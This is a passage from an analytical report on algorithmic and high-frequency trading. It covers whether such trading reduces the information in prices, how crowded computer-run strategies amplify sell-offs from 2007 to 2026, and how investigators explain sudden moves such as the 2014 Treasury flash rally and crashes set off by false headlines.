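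In their model, an investor can pay a cost *c* to learn about a share's value *v*, or can just look at the price, which reveals part of what the researchers know. It reveals only part because some orders have nothing to do with value, such as those of savers who need cash. Investors take up research until it leaves them no better off than those who skip it, which happens when

$$\frac{\text{Var}(v \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(v \mid \text{research})} = e^{2ac}$$

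The fraction divides the uncertainty that remains after looking at the price by the uncertainty that remains after doing the research, and *a* measures how much investors dislike risk. As the cost of research, *c*, approaches zero, the ratio approaches one, and the price reveals nearly everything the researchers know. If 2*ac* is 0.1, someone who looks only at the price must face about 11% more uncertainty than a researcher. Anything that reduces researchers' trading profits has roughly the same effect as raising *c*.

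### How a fast trader takes part of the gain

Suppose a fund spends $1.2 million on research, including research that finds nothing useful, and concludes that a share trading at $50 is worth $52. It wants a million shares, and every 100,000 it buys raises the price by 10 cents. If nobody notices the buying, the price climbs to $51 and the fund pays $50.50 on average. Once the price reaches $52, the fund has gained $1.5 million, or $300,000 after paying for the research.

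Now suppose an HFT's program recognises, from the steady flow of small purchases, that a large buyer is at work:

| Step | Shares | Price moves from | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund starts buying | 200,000 | $50.00 to $50.20 | $50.10 |
| HFT buys | 500,000 | $50.20 to $50.70 | $50.45 |
| Fund buys the rest | 800,000 | $50.70 to $51.50 | $51.10 |
| HFT sells | 500,000 | $51.50 to $51.00 | $51.25 |

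The HFT makes 80 cents a share, or $400,000, without knowing anything about the company. The fund's gain falls by the same amount, to $1.1 million, which no longer covers the cost of the research. If this happens often enough, the fund will stop doing the research.

The price still ends at $51, and part of the rise comes sooner, so the HFT hasn't made the price less accurate that day. The damage comes the next time, when the fund hasn't done the research and the price stays at $50 until the company publishes its results.

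Economists call this order anticipation. Stiglitz raised the concern in a 2014 speech about high-frequency trading, and Liyan Yang and Haoxiang Zhu later modeled it. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) describes their model, in which the informed investor does less research and also adds random trades to hide its intentions, which makes prices less informative. The paper also describes a model by Markus Baldauf and Joshua Mollner in which faster high-frequency traders reduce both research and the bid-ask spread, so narrow spreads don't show that research is still profitable.

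High-frequency traders (HFTs) seem able to spot large orders. Gider and colleagues cite studies of the Swedish and Canadian markets that found this, and the Canadian study also found that HFTs made large informed trades more expensive. But a study of UK shares found no significant effect on what institutions pay to trade.

A trader can also gain an advantage by buying better data. *Differential Access to Price Information in Financial Markets* (Easley, O'Hara and Yang, 2016) shows that, in theory, exchanges discourage research when they sell price data that only some traders receive.

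### What prices reveal before earnings announcements

Nobody can observe research that didn't happen, so economists look for its absence in prices. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, asked how much of the news in companies' quarterly earnings had reached share prices before the announcement. His measure, as Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, describe it, is

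$$\text{jump ratio} = \frac{\text{return from 1 day before to 2 days after the announcement}}{\text{return from 21 days before to 2 days after}}$$

If a share rises by 10% over the whole period and 4 percentage points of that come around the announcement, the ratio is 0.4. A higher ratio suggests that investors found out less beforehand. Weller's 54,879 observations each covered one share in one quarter. When algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, prices contained 9% to 13% less information before the announcement.

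Programs might trade more in shares that few people research anyway. To account for this, Weller used each share's earlier price to predict how much algorithmic trading it would attract. US shares normally trade in steps of one cent, whatever their price. A cent is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share, so it costs a program relatively less to outbid a waiting order for the expensive share, and programs trade such shares more. This method isolates the effect of programs only if a share's price level has no other connection with how much investors find out about it, which is a strong assumption.

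Lee and Watts could avoid that assumption because the SEC ran a randomised experiment. From October 2016, about 1,200 smaller companies' shares had to be quoted in steps of five cents, while about 1,400 stayed at one cent. The wider step makes it more expensive for a program to get ahead of other orders. Algorithmic trading fell by about 11% in the five-cent group. In the weeks before earnings announcements, these companies' share prices predicted the coming surprise better than before, and more people visited their pages in the SEC's filings database. The jump ratio also fell. Prices reacted to the announcements no more slowly than before.

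This is the strongest design in the literature. However, besides discouraging trading programs, the wider price step raised spreads and cut trading volume by about 18%, and either change could affect research. All the companies were worth $3 billion or less, so the results may not apply to the large companies that HFTs trade most. The jump ratio is also ambiguous, because it can rise when traders react more strongly to an announcement, even if research beforehand did not fall. The prediction of earnings surprises and the visits to company filings are better evidence of whether research changed.

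Companies may replace some of the missing research. *The Effect of Algorithmic Trading on Management Guidance* (Stephan, 2024) found that managers of companies with more algorithmic trading in their shares publish more and better forecasts of company results. These forecasts inform investors, but the managers learn nothing from a price that reflects their own forecasts.

### HFTs arrive at thirteen exchanges

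Earnings announcements concern a single quarter. Gider and colleagues studied longer horizons, using data from eighteen stock exchanges between 1993 and 2012. HFTs began trading on thirteen of them at different times from 2003 to 2009, but stayed out of the share markets in Seoul, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Singapore and Hong Kong, where transaction taxes, high fees or a ban on selling shares bought the same day made such trading unprofitable or impossible.

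For each exchange and year, Gider and colleagues calculated price informativeness much as Bai and colleagues had done for the United States. They then compared how it changed at exchanges where HFTs had arrived and at exchanges where they hadn't. These are the estimates in Gider and colleagues' 2019 draft, in cents of later yearly cash flow per dollar of assets:

| Years ahead | Average informativeness | Change after HFTs arrived | Change in standard deviations |
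|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 2.2 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −2.2 | −0.7 |

Gider and colleagues emphasise that the fall in informativeness grows with the horizon, but average informativeness grows too. From two years ahead onwards, the fall is between 74% and 88% of the average, with the smallest share at five years. The table therefore supports a contrast between next year's cash flow and later cash flows, but not a steady worsening as the horizon lengthens.

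A fall of that size is hard to take literally, since it would mean prices had lost most of their predictive power. It also fits poorly with the US figures given earlier, which show that prices of S&P 500 companies predicted earnings slightly better in the 2000s than in the 1990s. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Gider and colleagues measure changes relative to other exchanges and include smaller companies. Leaving out the US exchanges makes the estimated fall at five years slightly larger.

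The arrival dates are the weakest part of the study. Nobody recorded when HFTs started trading on each exchange, so the researchers rely on dates that others inferred from a jump in cancelled orders or a drop in trade size. In London, these two signs appeared two years apart. Gider and colleagues acknowledge that the dates are noisy, and they get similar results with alternative dates. They also tested other explanations for the fall, and concluded that the financial crisis, the growth of exchange-traded index funds and changes in the mix of listed companies couldn't account for it. However, with only eighteen exchanges, it is difficult to rule out everything else that changed in the same years.

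Mutual funds' behaviour provides some evidence that automated trading discourages research. After high-frequency traders arrived, funds' holdings moved closer to those of a fund that holds every company's shares in proportion to its market value, and funds changed their bets on particular companies less. Investors doing less research would probably behave this way, although in the 2019 draft the change in holdings faded after some years.

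### Better forecasts of next year, worse forecasts of later years

Investors might neglect the distant future even if nobody detected their orders, because new data and software make the near future easier to study. Olivier Dessaint, Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard examined the effect of alternative data, such as counts of visits to a retailer's website. Hombert (2021) reports in *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* that they found forecasts of short-term earnings had kept improving since the early 2000s, while forecasts of long-term earnings had become less accurate. Website visits mostly help to predict the next quarter's earnings, since earnings in five years depend more on strategy and innovation, which are harder to infer from such data.

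Hombert presents this as a finding about markets. But Huang and You point out in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* that Dessaint and colleagues studied the forecasts of stock analysts, who may have little incentive to get distant earnings right. Investors with money at stake could behave differently.

Huang and You's 2026 paper covers 3,642 actively managed US share funds from 2010 to 2023. They count a fund as using AI from the quarter it first employs a manager with AI expertise. They used a language model to identify this expertise from managers' published biographies, then checked its answers. By 2023 there were 172 such funds, about 8% of the total.

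One study tested whether companies whose shares a fund bought went on to earn more. After a fund adopted AI, its trades became better at predicting earnings changes over the next four quarters and worse at predicting those nine to twelve quarters ahead, compared with the trades of similar funds. The same pattern appeared among shares that a fund held throughout, so the funds hadn't merely switched to companies with more predictable short-term earnings. The funds that adopted AI also turned over their holdings about a third faster.

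Huang and You give two reasons. First, a decade of quarterly data contains fewer than thirty usable observations for a forecast three years ahead, which is very few for training a complex model. Second, an investor who correctly predicts next quarter's earnings can collect the profit within weeks, but one who makes a correct three-year forecast has to tie up money for much longer, and other things can go wrong in the meantime.

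Share prices changed in the same way. Huang and You looked at companies in which an existing shareholder with at least a 1% stake adopted AI. These companies' prices became more informative about the next year's earnings and less informative about earnings in the third year. Studying existing shareholders helps rule out the possibility that AI funds simply chose companies with such prices. A visible effect is still a little surprising, because AI funds owned only 3.3% of the average company's shares. Funds may also change their strategy more broadly when they hire a manager with AI expertise. Most of the data come from before the spread of generative AI, so funds using the tools of 2026 may have less difficulty with long-term forecasts.

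### What managers can learn from a share price

The board of a supermarket chain knows the chain's sales before investors do. If investors buy card-payment data and trade on it, the share price will predict the next quarter's earnings better, but it will mostly reflect what the board already knows. Outside investors may know more than the board about a rival's plans or about demand in three years. A price that reflects this knowledge is useful to the board in deciding whether to build another warehouse, and Bond and colleagues' distinction between forecasting and revealing matters most for such decisions.

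Economists look for signs that managers learn from share prices by measuring investment-to-price sensitivity, which is how much more a company invests when the market values it more highly. Some of this sensitivity would exist even if managers never looked at the share price, because good news about demand raises both investment and the price. Researchers therefore look for something that changes the information in prices and check whether the sensitivity changes too.

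*Algorithmic Trading and Investment-To-Price Sensitivity* (Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev, 2022), a draft covering US companies from 1996 to 2019, found that algorithmic trading increased the effect of share prices on the next year's capital spending by 50% on average. To check that algorithmic trading was the cause, the researchers used the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of software that updated quotes automatically, and compared companies listed there with those on Nasdaq. In a separate analysis of 120 shares, they found that share prices had less effect on capital spending where fast traders had more chances to profit from out-of-date quotes.

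The published version, *The good and evil of algos* (Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev, 2025), concentrates on this difference between kinds of program. Programs that supply liquidity encourage research, make investment more sensitive to prices and are associated with better company performance. The reverse holds for programs that demand liquidity. This fits the example of the fund and its million shares. A market-making program lowers the fund's costs, while the HFT that bought ahead of the fund raised them.

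The claim that algorithmic trading helps overall is less certain. In their 2022 draft, Aliyev and colleagues found that people downloaded more of a company's filings from the SEC's database when programs traded its shares more. Lee and Watts used the SEC's randomised experiment and found more visits to the same database when programs traded less. The periods and companies differ, but the experiment deserves more weight. Aliyev and colleagues also cite a study by Mao Ye and others in which wider price steps reduced algorithmic trading and made investment more sensitive to share prices.

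Huang and You found that investment responded less to share prices at companies in which AI funds owned more shares. They think managers noticed that prices had become less informative about the long term and relied on them less. They acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily make investment worse, because managers may have turned to better sources.

### Why faster prices can contain less

These findings are compatible with the evidence that programs bring news into prices quickly. Someone has to discover a fact before anyone can trade on it, and programs may speed up the trading while reducing the reward for the discovery. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) found in *Warp Speed Price Moves* that earnings announcements almost always make the company's share price jump. A jump shows fast adjustment, but it also means that the price hadn't fully reflected the news before. If the fund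 in the example gives up research and the share goes from $50 to $52 within a millisecond of the announcement, the market will look extremely efficient to anyone who measures only the reaction, even though the price was $2 too low for weeks beforehand.

Information shares can't reveal this loss, because an order that the fund never sends doesn't appear in any exchange's records.

Less research isn't always a loss to society. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) shows in a model that as information becomes cheaper, traders invest too much in it and then trade too much on it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a related point in 1971. Learning a company's earnings a week early can make a trader rich, but it does little to improve anyone's decision about what to build, since the earnings will soon be public.

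This makes the best-identified results less important in practice. Weller's study and the randomised experiment concern news that companies were about to publish. A loss of information about earnings several years away would matter much more to companies and lenders, but the evidence for it relies on uncertain dates for the arrival of HFT and on a small group of funds that Huang and You inferred were using AI.

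## Can crowded computer-run strategies push prices away from value?

Investors who research an asset's value can't keep its price near that value if they can't afford to hold their positions. One cause is crowding, where many traders hold similar positions or follow similar rules and so tend to sell together. This selling usually takes hours or weeks, so people have time to notice it, though they may not understand it until later.

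### How one fund's sale forces others to sell

Suppose five funds own the same shares because their models rank companies in similar ways. Each owns $5 billion of the shares, bought with $1 billion of its investors' money and $4 billion of borrowed money. Its leverage (the ratio of its holdings to its own capital) is five, the most its lenders allow. Selling $1 billion of the shares lowers their price by 1%.

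One fund then loses money on something unrelated and sells $2 billion of the shares to raise cash, which lowers the price by 2%. Each of the other four loses $100 million, a tenth of its capital. It now owns $4.9 billion of shares, but with $900 million of capital it may own only $4.5 billion, so it has to sell $400 million. The next two rounds look like this, if for simplicity the funds sell at the price before each round:

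| What lowers the price | Fall | Capital left per fund | Shares it may own | Shares it must sell | Sales by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fund's sale | 2% | $900m | $4.50bn | $400m | $1.60bn |
| First round of forced sales | 1.6% | $828m | $4.14bn | $288m | $1.15bn |
| Second round of forced sales | 1.15% | $780m | $3.90bn | $191m | $0.76bn |

The rounds get smaller, and the price settles about 6.5% below where it began, although nothing has changed at the companies. The size of each fall depends on the one before:

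$$\text{next fall} = k\,(L-1)\,P \times \text{last fall}$$

Here *k* is the price impact (1% per billion dollars), *L* is leverage and *P* is the funds' combined holdings in billions of dollars. At the start the multiplier is 0.01 × 4 × 20, or 0.8. Much as with the branching ratio described earlier, chain reactions die out when the multiplier is below one and can grow when it is above one. If the four funds had together owned $40 billion of the shares, the multiplier would have been 1.6, and the first round of forced sales would have moved the price more than the sale that triggered it.

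Lenders often make this worse by tightening their limits when prices become volatile. If they had cut the maximum leverage to 4.5 after the first fall, the four funds would have had to sell $3.4 billion in the first round instead of $1.6 billion.

Many funds also sell short, meaning they borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. When similar funds reduce their positions at the same time, they push down the prices of shares they own by selling them and push up the prices of shares they have bet against by buying them back. The market as a whole may hardly move.

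### Which rules push prices towards value

A fund that compares prices with its own estimates of value buys shares that look cheap, which pushes prices towards value if the estimates are good. But when a cheap share gets cheaper, the fund's lenders see a loss. In the example, the four funds may all have thought the shares were a bargain at 6.5% below the starting price, but they still had to sell.

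Trend-following funds buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. This can speed up a price's adjustment if news spreads slowly. But a pure trend follower doesn't estimate value, so it can't judge when the adjustment has gone far enough, and it reacts to a fall caused by forced sales just as it would to one caused by bad news.

Volatility-control funds try to keep the size of their own ups and downs steady. In the simplest version,

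$$\text{shares held} = \text{capital} \times \frac{\text{target volatility}}{\text{recent volatility}}$$

A fund with $10 billion and a volatility target of 10% holds $10 billion of shares when recent volatility is 10%, but only $5 billion when it is 20%. It sells the other half whether the shares are cheap or expensive. Volatility usually jumps when prices fall, so these funds tend to sell after falls and buy back when the market is calm.

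Nobody can observe fundamental value, so evidence that crowding has pushed prices away from it is indirect. The most convincing sign is a price that moves sharply without news and soon moves back. Losses concentrated in positions funds share are a weaker sign, because the funds may have been wrong about the same companies.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the best-known computer-run share funds suffered losses that were practically impossible under their models. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such day in the history of the universe. AQR, D.E. Shaw and Goldman Sachs were among the managers that disclosed large losses that month, according to *Billion-dollar losses as quant funds battle volatility surge*.

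Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. It lost almost 7% over the three days from Tuesday 7 August, then made nearly 6% on the Friday. With the leverage many funds used, the loss would have been several times larger. The S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher.

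Khandani and Lo's explanation is that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash. Its sales caused losses at funds with similar holdings, which then had to reduce their positions too. In the version published in 2011, they identified two bursts of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also simulated a fast market-making strategy, which made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They took this as a sign that market makers had suddenly withdrawn their capital starting on 8 August, when other funds needed buyers.

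This is the clearest case of crowding pushing prices away from value. News is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to hurt one set of companies and help another for three days, then do the opposite on the fourth. Khandani and Lo inferred that there was a forced seller but never identified it. The worst of the disruption lasted less than a week, but they found signs of disruption from July until the end of the year in portfolios built on standard valuation measures.

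### Products that had to buy volatility on 5 February 2018

The forced trades of February 2018 were easier to predict because the sellers of certain investment products had published the rule that produced those trades. The products followed futures on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US shares to move over the next month. Some promised twice the futures' daily return, and others promised the opposite of the daily return.

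Suppose one product of each kind has $1 billion, and the futures rise by 20% in a day:

- The inverse product starts with a bet of $1 billion against the futures. It loses $200 million, which leaves it with $800 million, while the bet has grown to $1.2 billion. To shrink the bet to $800 million, it has to buy $400 million of futures.
- The doubled product starts with $2 billion of futures. It gains $400 million, so it now has $1.4 billion of its own and $2.4 billion of futures. It needs $2.8 billion of futures, so it also has to buy $400 million.

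In general, a product with assets *A* that promises *L* times the daily return has to buy

$$L(L-1)\,A\,r$$

of futures after a rise of *r*. Investors in the two products had made opposite bets, but both products had to buy at the same time of day, when the futures had already risen.

On 5 February, after strong US wage figures had unsettled investors, the S&P 500 fell by 4%. The VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash and far more than a fall of that size would normally cause, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Contracts equal to about a quarter of the VIX futures market traded within one minute, shortly after 4 p.m. The rise in the VIX also far exceeded the change in expectations of future volatility, according to ETF Stream's *BIS examination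 presents VIX verdict*. Maizels's *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (2018) adds that measures of currency and interest-rate volatility rose much less, and attributes some of the rise in the VIX to the products' purchases.

Real news that day justified some increase in the VIX. But the timing of the trades and the calm in other markets are good evidence that the products pushed it too high. The VIX was back below 20 by 14 February. By then the largest inverse product had lost most of its value, and its issuer, Credit Suisse, closed it that month.

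The evidence is much stronger for volatility than for share prices. Dealers who sell VIX futures can hedge by selling share-index futures, so the products may have added to the fall in shares. But much of that fall came before the burst of trading after 4 p.m.

### The carry trade in August 2024

A carry trade is a bet on the gap between interest rates in two countries. An investor might borrow yen at a low rate and buy assets elsewhere that pay more. The trade loses money if the yen rises. Investors who close it must buy yen to repay their loans, which pushes the yen up further and hurts everyone else with the same trade.

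The yen had already begun to rise when weak US economic data alarmed investors in early August 2024. On Monday 5 August, Japan's Nikkei share index fell by 12.4%, its worst day since 1987. On Tuesday it rose by 10.2%, and markets stabilised quickly. The BIS bulletin *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024) concludes that investors closing leveraged trades amplified the first reaction to the data, and that rising margins (the collateral that lenders and exchanges demand) added to the pressure.

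Japanese companies can't plausibly have lost an eighth of their value on Monday and regained most of it on Tuesday, so the worst of the gap between price and value seems to have lasted about a day. Investors did have some reason to sell, given the data. This case is weaker evidence about computer-run strategies than the previous two, because people can make carry trades without a program, and many had.

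### Six weeks of losses in summer 2025

Losses on crowded positions can also build up over weeks. From June to late July 2025, computer-run US share funds lost a little on many days, with no single event to explain it. Goldman Sachs estimated the total loss at 4.2%, a figure quoted in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble*.

MSCI, which sells risk models to investors, split share returns into parts associated with characteristics such as profitability, recent price rises and sensitivity to the market. These parts moved together in an unusual way, especially among shares that many funds had bet against. MSCI thought funds closing crowded positions could plausibly explain this. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) likewise describes funds losing money on bets against shares as they tried to leave crowded trades.

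Funds regained only about 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). A recovery in the funds' returns is also weaker evidence of mispricing than a reversal in the prices of the same shares, since the funds may have changed their holdings. Some of the shares they bet against may have risen for good reason. Crowding probably explains part of the losses, but the evidence that it pushed prices away from value is much weaker than for 2007.

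### The AI sell-offs of 2026

Several episodes in 2026 looked similar, and most involved shares in AI companies. Mackenzie and Cooper reported for Reuters in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that trend-following computer-run funds lost a quarter of the year's gains in about two weeks in July, as crowded trades lost money. Hedge funds sold more technology shares that month than Goldman Sachs had ever recorded. Vincent Lin of Goldman nevertheless called it a "healthy reset" in the bank's *Are hedge funds still bullish on AI stocks* and said that funds still believed in AI shares. If he is right, much of the selling did not reflect a new judgment about value. But Goldman is a broker for these funds, and investors rarely say they have lost confidence in shares they still own.

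A larger sell-off began in October 2026. Between the pandemic and the end of 2025, there was no day when stock pickers, computer-run share funds and funds that mix strategies each lost more than 0.8%. In 2026 this happened on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that funds trying to be independent of the market's direction lost 2.48% that month, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%.

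On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' fear that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay the construction of data centres. Rule-based selling then continued for weeks. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that by 25 November, volatility-control funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, and Goldman Sachs expected trend followers to sell another $68 billion within five trading days, even though shares had recently recovered somewhat.

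The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 concludes that known weaknesses amplified some market moves that year, but that the effects on other markets were limited. In its clearest example, hedge funds with similar leveraged bond trades probably contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs as they cut back.

Nobody can yet separate the effect of crowding on AI share prices from the effect of news. A delay to data centres would reduce chipmakers' earnings, and funds that all owned chipmakers would lose money together even if every price were right. The volatility-control funds' sales did not depend on any view about AI, so they may well have pushed prices too low, but nobody knows by how much or for how long.

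### Why crowding is hard to see beforehand

An obvious way to measure crowding is to add up what funds own and compare it with normal trading volume. Suppose six funds each own 10 million shares of a company, 10 million of its shares trade each day, and sellers can account for a fifth of that volume without moving the price much. Each fund calculates that it could sell its whole position in five days, but if all six sell at once, they need thirty. A fund can't see the others' positions in its own records, and public filings help little because large US managers have to publish their holdings only once a quarter, up to 45 days after the quarter ends, and the filings leave out short positions.

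Brokers that lend to hedge funds know more, which is why many of these figures come from Goldman Sachs. But each broker sees only its own clients, and brokers don't all group funds in the same way. For roughly the first two weeks of January 2026, Goldman put the losses of computer-run funds at about 1%, and UBS put the losses of US-focused computer-run funds at 2.8%, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026).

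Researchers can also look for shares that move together more than their industries and other known characteristics would explain, much as MSCI did. This method needs no data on holdings, but the warning may come late because the shares may not move together until the funds have started to sell.

Official data also have gaps. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the yen carry trade was worth roughly ¥40 trillion ($250 billion) before the turmoil of August 2024, and warn that the true figure was probably higher. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) found that hedge funds had become more exposed to the markets at the centre of the turmoil, but its data ended before the turmoil began.

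Portfolios that share a risk can also look different on paper. One fund may own chipmakers, another power companies and a third the bonds of data-centre builders, and all three lose if spending on AI slows. Knowing that a trade is crowded doesn't tell investors when it will fail. Goldman described AI trades as crowded in July 2026, but a fund that sold everything then might have missed gains before the October fall. In late October, after their losses, stock pickers were still up 8.8% for the year.

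### Do other machines close the gap?

When forced sales make a share too cheap, anyone with spare cash can profit by buying it, and programs can search thousands of shares for such bargains. Buying of this kind presumably helped prices recover on 10 August 2007 and 6 August 2024. Not all computer-run funds get caught in the same trades. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* reports that in October 2026, when many hedge funds lost money, D.E. Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.7% and Quantedge made 7.2%.

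To close the gap between price and value, a buyer needs enough capital and the ability to hold the position. High-frequency traders are poorly placed to do this because they keep their positions small, as they did in the 2010 Flash Crash. Funds that know the shares well are often the ones that already own them and have to sell. In August 2007, according to Khandani and Lo, the market makers left on the third day of that week. Other traders may also find it more profitable to widen the gap first. If they know that a product has to buy futures at 4 p.m., they can buy at 3 p.m. and sell to it an hour later.

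So arbitrage seems to close these gaps, but over days rather than milliseconds. That is still fairly quick for a company deciding whether to build a factory. A gap of a few days matters mostly to those who have to trade during it, including the funds' own investors.

### People crowd too

People who don't follow a program have done much the same. By October 26, 2026, stock pickers had lost 3.8% for the month, compared with 1.1% for computer-run funds, according to Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026). In part of October 2025, computer-run funds lost 1.7% while stock pickers roughly broke even, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*. Neither group seems consistently better at avoiding crowded trades. The forced sales by mutual funds described earlier also pushed prices away from value, and they did not require computers.

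Small investors joined the selling on 5 November 2026. With less than an hour of trading left, their net sales of individual shares stood at $338 million, but they bought back more than $100 million in the last ten minutes and ended the day with net sales of $151 million, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). The volatility-control funds' $400 billion averages about $14 billion per trading day.

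Borrowed money and shared risk limits therefore look like better explanations of crowding than automation itself. Programs may, however, increase the amount of money that follows a fixed rule. Some of the small investors changed their minds within an hour on 5 November, whereas a volatility-control fund keeps selling until volatility falls or its managers overrule the program.

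## Can people still explain why a price moved?

The products that had to buy volatility futures in February 2018 followed a published trading rule, so anyone could work out why they were buying. Few price moves are that easy to explain. Investigators usually have to reconstruct what happened from order records, and even very good records can leave it unclear why the price moved.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

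On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds, known as Treasuries, jumped and fell back within twelve minutes. Traders usually quote a bond's yield, the yearly return a buyer gets, which falls when the price rises. The yield on the ten-year Treasury dropped from 2.02% at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86% about six minutes later, and was back at 1.99% by 9:45. Such a drop raises the bond's price by about 1.4%, a large move for one of the most heavily traded assets in the world, though an ordinary one for a single share. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998, the daily range had been wider on only three days, all after major policy announcements.

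The only notable news that day was a slightly weak retail sales report at 8:30. According to the *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by the U.S. Treasury and four other US authorities, a surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by about 2 basis points, but this time it fell by 11 basis points in 25 minutes. The reaction may have been strong because investors were nervous about the world economy and many funds were closing bets on higher interest rates. Neither fact explains why the yield plunged an hour later and then recovered.

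The report came out on 13 July 2015, nearly nine months after the event. Staff had records from the two main electronic platforms for Treasuries and from the futures exchange. The records identified the firms and were detailed enough to rebuild the order book millisecond by millisecond. For comparison, staff obtained the same data for sixteen other days, four of them volatile.

These records ruled out the usual explanations. Nobody had sent a mistyped or exceptionally large order, stop orders played little part, and no type of firm changed its holdings by much during the twelve minutes. Waiting orders for the ten-year Treasury were at about a fifth of their usual level. Firms that trade for themselves, almost entirely by program, did 73.5% of the platform trading in that bond while its price rose. Some of their programs sold through limit orders, as market makers do. Others bought by accepting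 offers in the order book, mostly adding to existing positions, and accounted for much of the buying pressure. The records don't show why those programs bought.

Thin order books and aggressive buying can make a price move larger, but they don't explain why the move started at 9:33 or reversed at 9:39. The report therefore named no single cause. Its data also left out interest-rate options, swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments), and trades between dealers and their customers, so the move may have started in trading that the staff couldn't see.

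Others have since proposed explanations. Sixteen months after the event, analysts at JPMorgan argued that the trouble began in the bonds themselves, not in futures as many believed, according to ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan has new theory about what really caused the flash rally* (2016). In *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, Levine, Hale and Floridi counted ultrafast crashes and spikes in individual shares during the three minutes after the share market opened at 9:30. They found 2.6 times as many as in any three-minute period of the previous ten weekdays. They suggest that programs detected the instability and moved money from shares into Treasuries.

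Whatever unsettled the share market could also have unsettled Treasuries directly, so the timing, though striking, doesn't establish a flight to safety. That would also have been expected to leave somebody holding many more Treasuries, but the joint report found only modest changes in holdings in the markets it covered.

### How a program trades on text

It should be easier to explain a price move when the cause is a sentence that anyone can read. Some programs trade on news reports, company filings or social media posts. A simple one might work like this:

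1. It receives the text and looks for names, to work out which assets the text concerns.
2. It scores the tone, for example by dividing the number of negative words by the total number of words.
3. It compares the score with a limit its owner has set, and perhaps checks how reliable the source is.
4. If the score passes the limit, it buys or sells.

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." If a program scores news by its share of negative words, and its list includes "explosions" and "injured", the post scores 2/12, or about 17%, which is extremely negative for a news item. The calculation doesn't test whether the report is true.

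### Two false headlines

The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. in New York. *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013) reported that afternoon that the S&P 500 had lost $136 billion in about two minutes. This was just under 1% of the index's value. Prices recovered within minutes, once the Associated Press and the White House denied the story.

Many accounts blame programs for the crash. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that most of the sellers were computers. Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, calls the fall a computer-based event because of its speed. But the trader Brown, in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, writes that on his charts the selling began about two minutes after the tweet, which is a very long time for a program and plenty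 of time for a person to read twelve words and sell. One blogger's charts are weak evidence, but so is the speed of the fall on its own. The two explanations could both be partly right if a few people sold first and programs that had never seen the tweet then reacted to the falling price and did most of the selling.

The second error began on 7 April 2025, when share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. Somebody apparently misunderstood a television interview with his adviser Kevin Hassett, and posts on X reported that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. One came from an account with more than 850,000 followers. US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The White House called the report fake, and by 10:40 shares had lost more than $2.2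 trillion of their gains, The Journal reported.

Here too the accounts differ about who drove prices. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines set off high-frequency trading. According to Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* (2025), it is more likely that funds and other institutions pushed prices up in a thin market. Both explanations can be true, since a fund can use a fast trading program to buy.

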